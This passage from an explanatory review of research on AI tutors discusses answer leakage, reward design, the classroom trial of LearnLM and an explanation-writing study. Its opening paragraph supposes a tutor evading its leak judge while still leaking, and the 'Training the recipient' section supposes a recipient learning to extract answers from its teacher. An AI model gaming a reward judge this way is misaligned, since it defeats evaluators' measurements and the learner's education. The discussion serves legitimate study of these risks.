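The 2025 training reduced leaks by as much as four-fifths on its own measure but only from 93% to 83% on the new one. The tutor may have learned to avoid the kinds of leak its judge counted while still handing over solutions in other ways. Or much of what the new judge counts as handover may be harmless. To find out, someone could run both judges on the same conversations, with both sets of instructions, and have experienced teachers read the conversations where the judges' results differ. Until then, leak rates from different papers can't be compared.

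A still narrower definition of leaking gives a much lower rate. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) used a teacher model that knew the correct solution and was told not to reveal it while commenting on a recipient's failed attempts. The researchers searched the teacher's messages for the answer, had a judge model check whether they revealed the solution, and found leaks in 0.3% of cases. The teachers were also stronger models than the 7B tutor, which may account for part of the difference.

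### Training the recipient

Klissarov and colleagues then trained the recipient, which creates an incentive for leakage on the recipient's side too. If the recipient is rewarded for reaching the right answer during a conversation, and its teacher knows that answer, the recipient could learn to extract it from the teacher. Macina and colleagues cite a related paper, *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (Cook, Antognini and colleagues, 2026), for the point that leakage threatens the validity of such experiments because it reduces the task to copying.

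Cook and colleagues trained a recipient on competition maths in conversations of up to four turns. They then tested it on problems revealed one piece at a time, where the other speaker supplied only missing parts of the question and there was no solution to extract. The trained recipient solved 69.9% of the maths problems, compared with 62.7% before training and 63.7% for a model trained to solve problems in a single turn. Copying can't explain this improvement, so the recipient had learned something about using new information as it arrives. On complete problems, which required no conversation, it did about as well as the single-turn model (94.1% against 94.4%).

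The recipient became better at learning from a teacher, but no better at working alone than ordinary training would have made it. Learning from a teacher is a useful skill for an assistant that has to take corrections from its users, but a pupil about to sit an exam needs to be able to work alone.

### Beyond the next problem

EDUARDO rewards the tutor for the recipient's success on the next problem, so training can remove teaching moves that take longer to help. After training, the 27B tutor asked for justifications more than twice as often (21.8% of its teaching moves, up from 9.0%) and supplied answers much less often (2.2%, down from 15.5%), but it stopped asking the recipient to work independently. As Macina and colleagues point out, good teachers withdraw their help as a pupil improves, but the benefit takes several problems to appear and the reward covers only one.

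They did not test EDUARDO with people, and there is little evidence on tutors of this kind. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on tutoring by language models and finds that many studies evaluate teaching style, far fewer measure what people learned, and fewer still test transfer or later retention. It also concludes that such tutors can help people learn, depending on how the lesson is structured and how engaged the learner is.

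The closest trial involved 165 pupils in classrooms at five British secondary schools in the summer of 2025. Eedi, an education company, ran it with Google DeepMind. Pupils who answered a maths question wrongly got a fixed hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat in which Google's tutoring model LearnLM drafted the messages and a human tutor approved or edited each one.

Pupils corrected their mistake on the problem at hand about equally often in chats with LearnLM (93.0%) and with a human tutor (91.2%). The difference was larger on the next topic, where *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports success rates of 66.8% with LearnLM and 61.7% with a human tutor. The researchers estimate a 93.6% probability that LearnLM was better for transfer, so the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Eedi reports that success on a new problem was about 10 points higher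 with LearnLM than with the fixed hint.

LearnLM would not have stood out in a simulated test of aided accuracy. When Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tested an experimental version of LearnLM 2.0, it raised their recipient's solve rate by only 4.3 points, less than half as much as the untrained 7B model did, and leaked answers in 0.9% of conversations. The classroom trial may have used a different version, and its human tutors could correct the model's mistakes. They most often edited a message because the model's persistent questions were frustrating the pupil (44.3% of edits). A simulated recipient doesn't get frustrated, so training with one wouldn't teach a tutor when to stop asking. The trial also had no group whose tutor gave the answers, so it can't show that withholding them caused the better results.

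*Practice Less, Explain More* (2026) reports a calculus experiment with 92 people that is relevant to the habit EDUARDO strengthened most clearly, asking learners to justify themselves. Some participants wrote explanations in their own words and received feedback from a language model, some chose explanations from a menu, and some only practised. After an hour, the three groups did about equally well on the final test. On new problems that lacked the information needed to solve them, those who had written explanations explained the difficulty better than those who had only practised, by 11.9 percentage points, but they were not significantly better at choosing the right answer. They had completed far fewer practice problems, so writing explanations at least seems to have made up for the lost practice.
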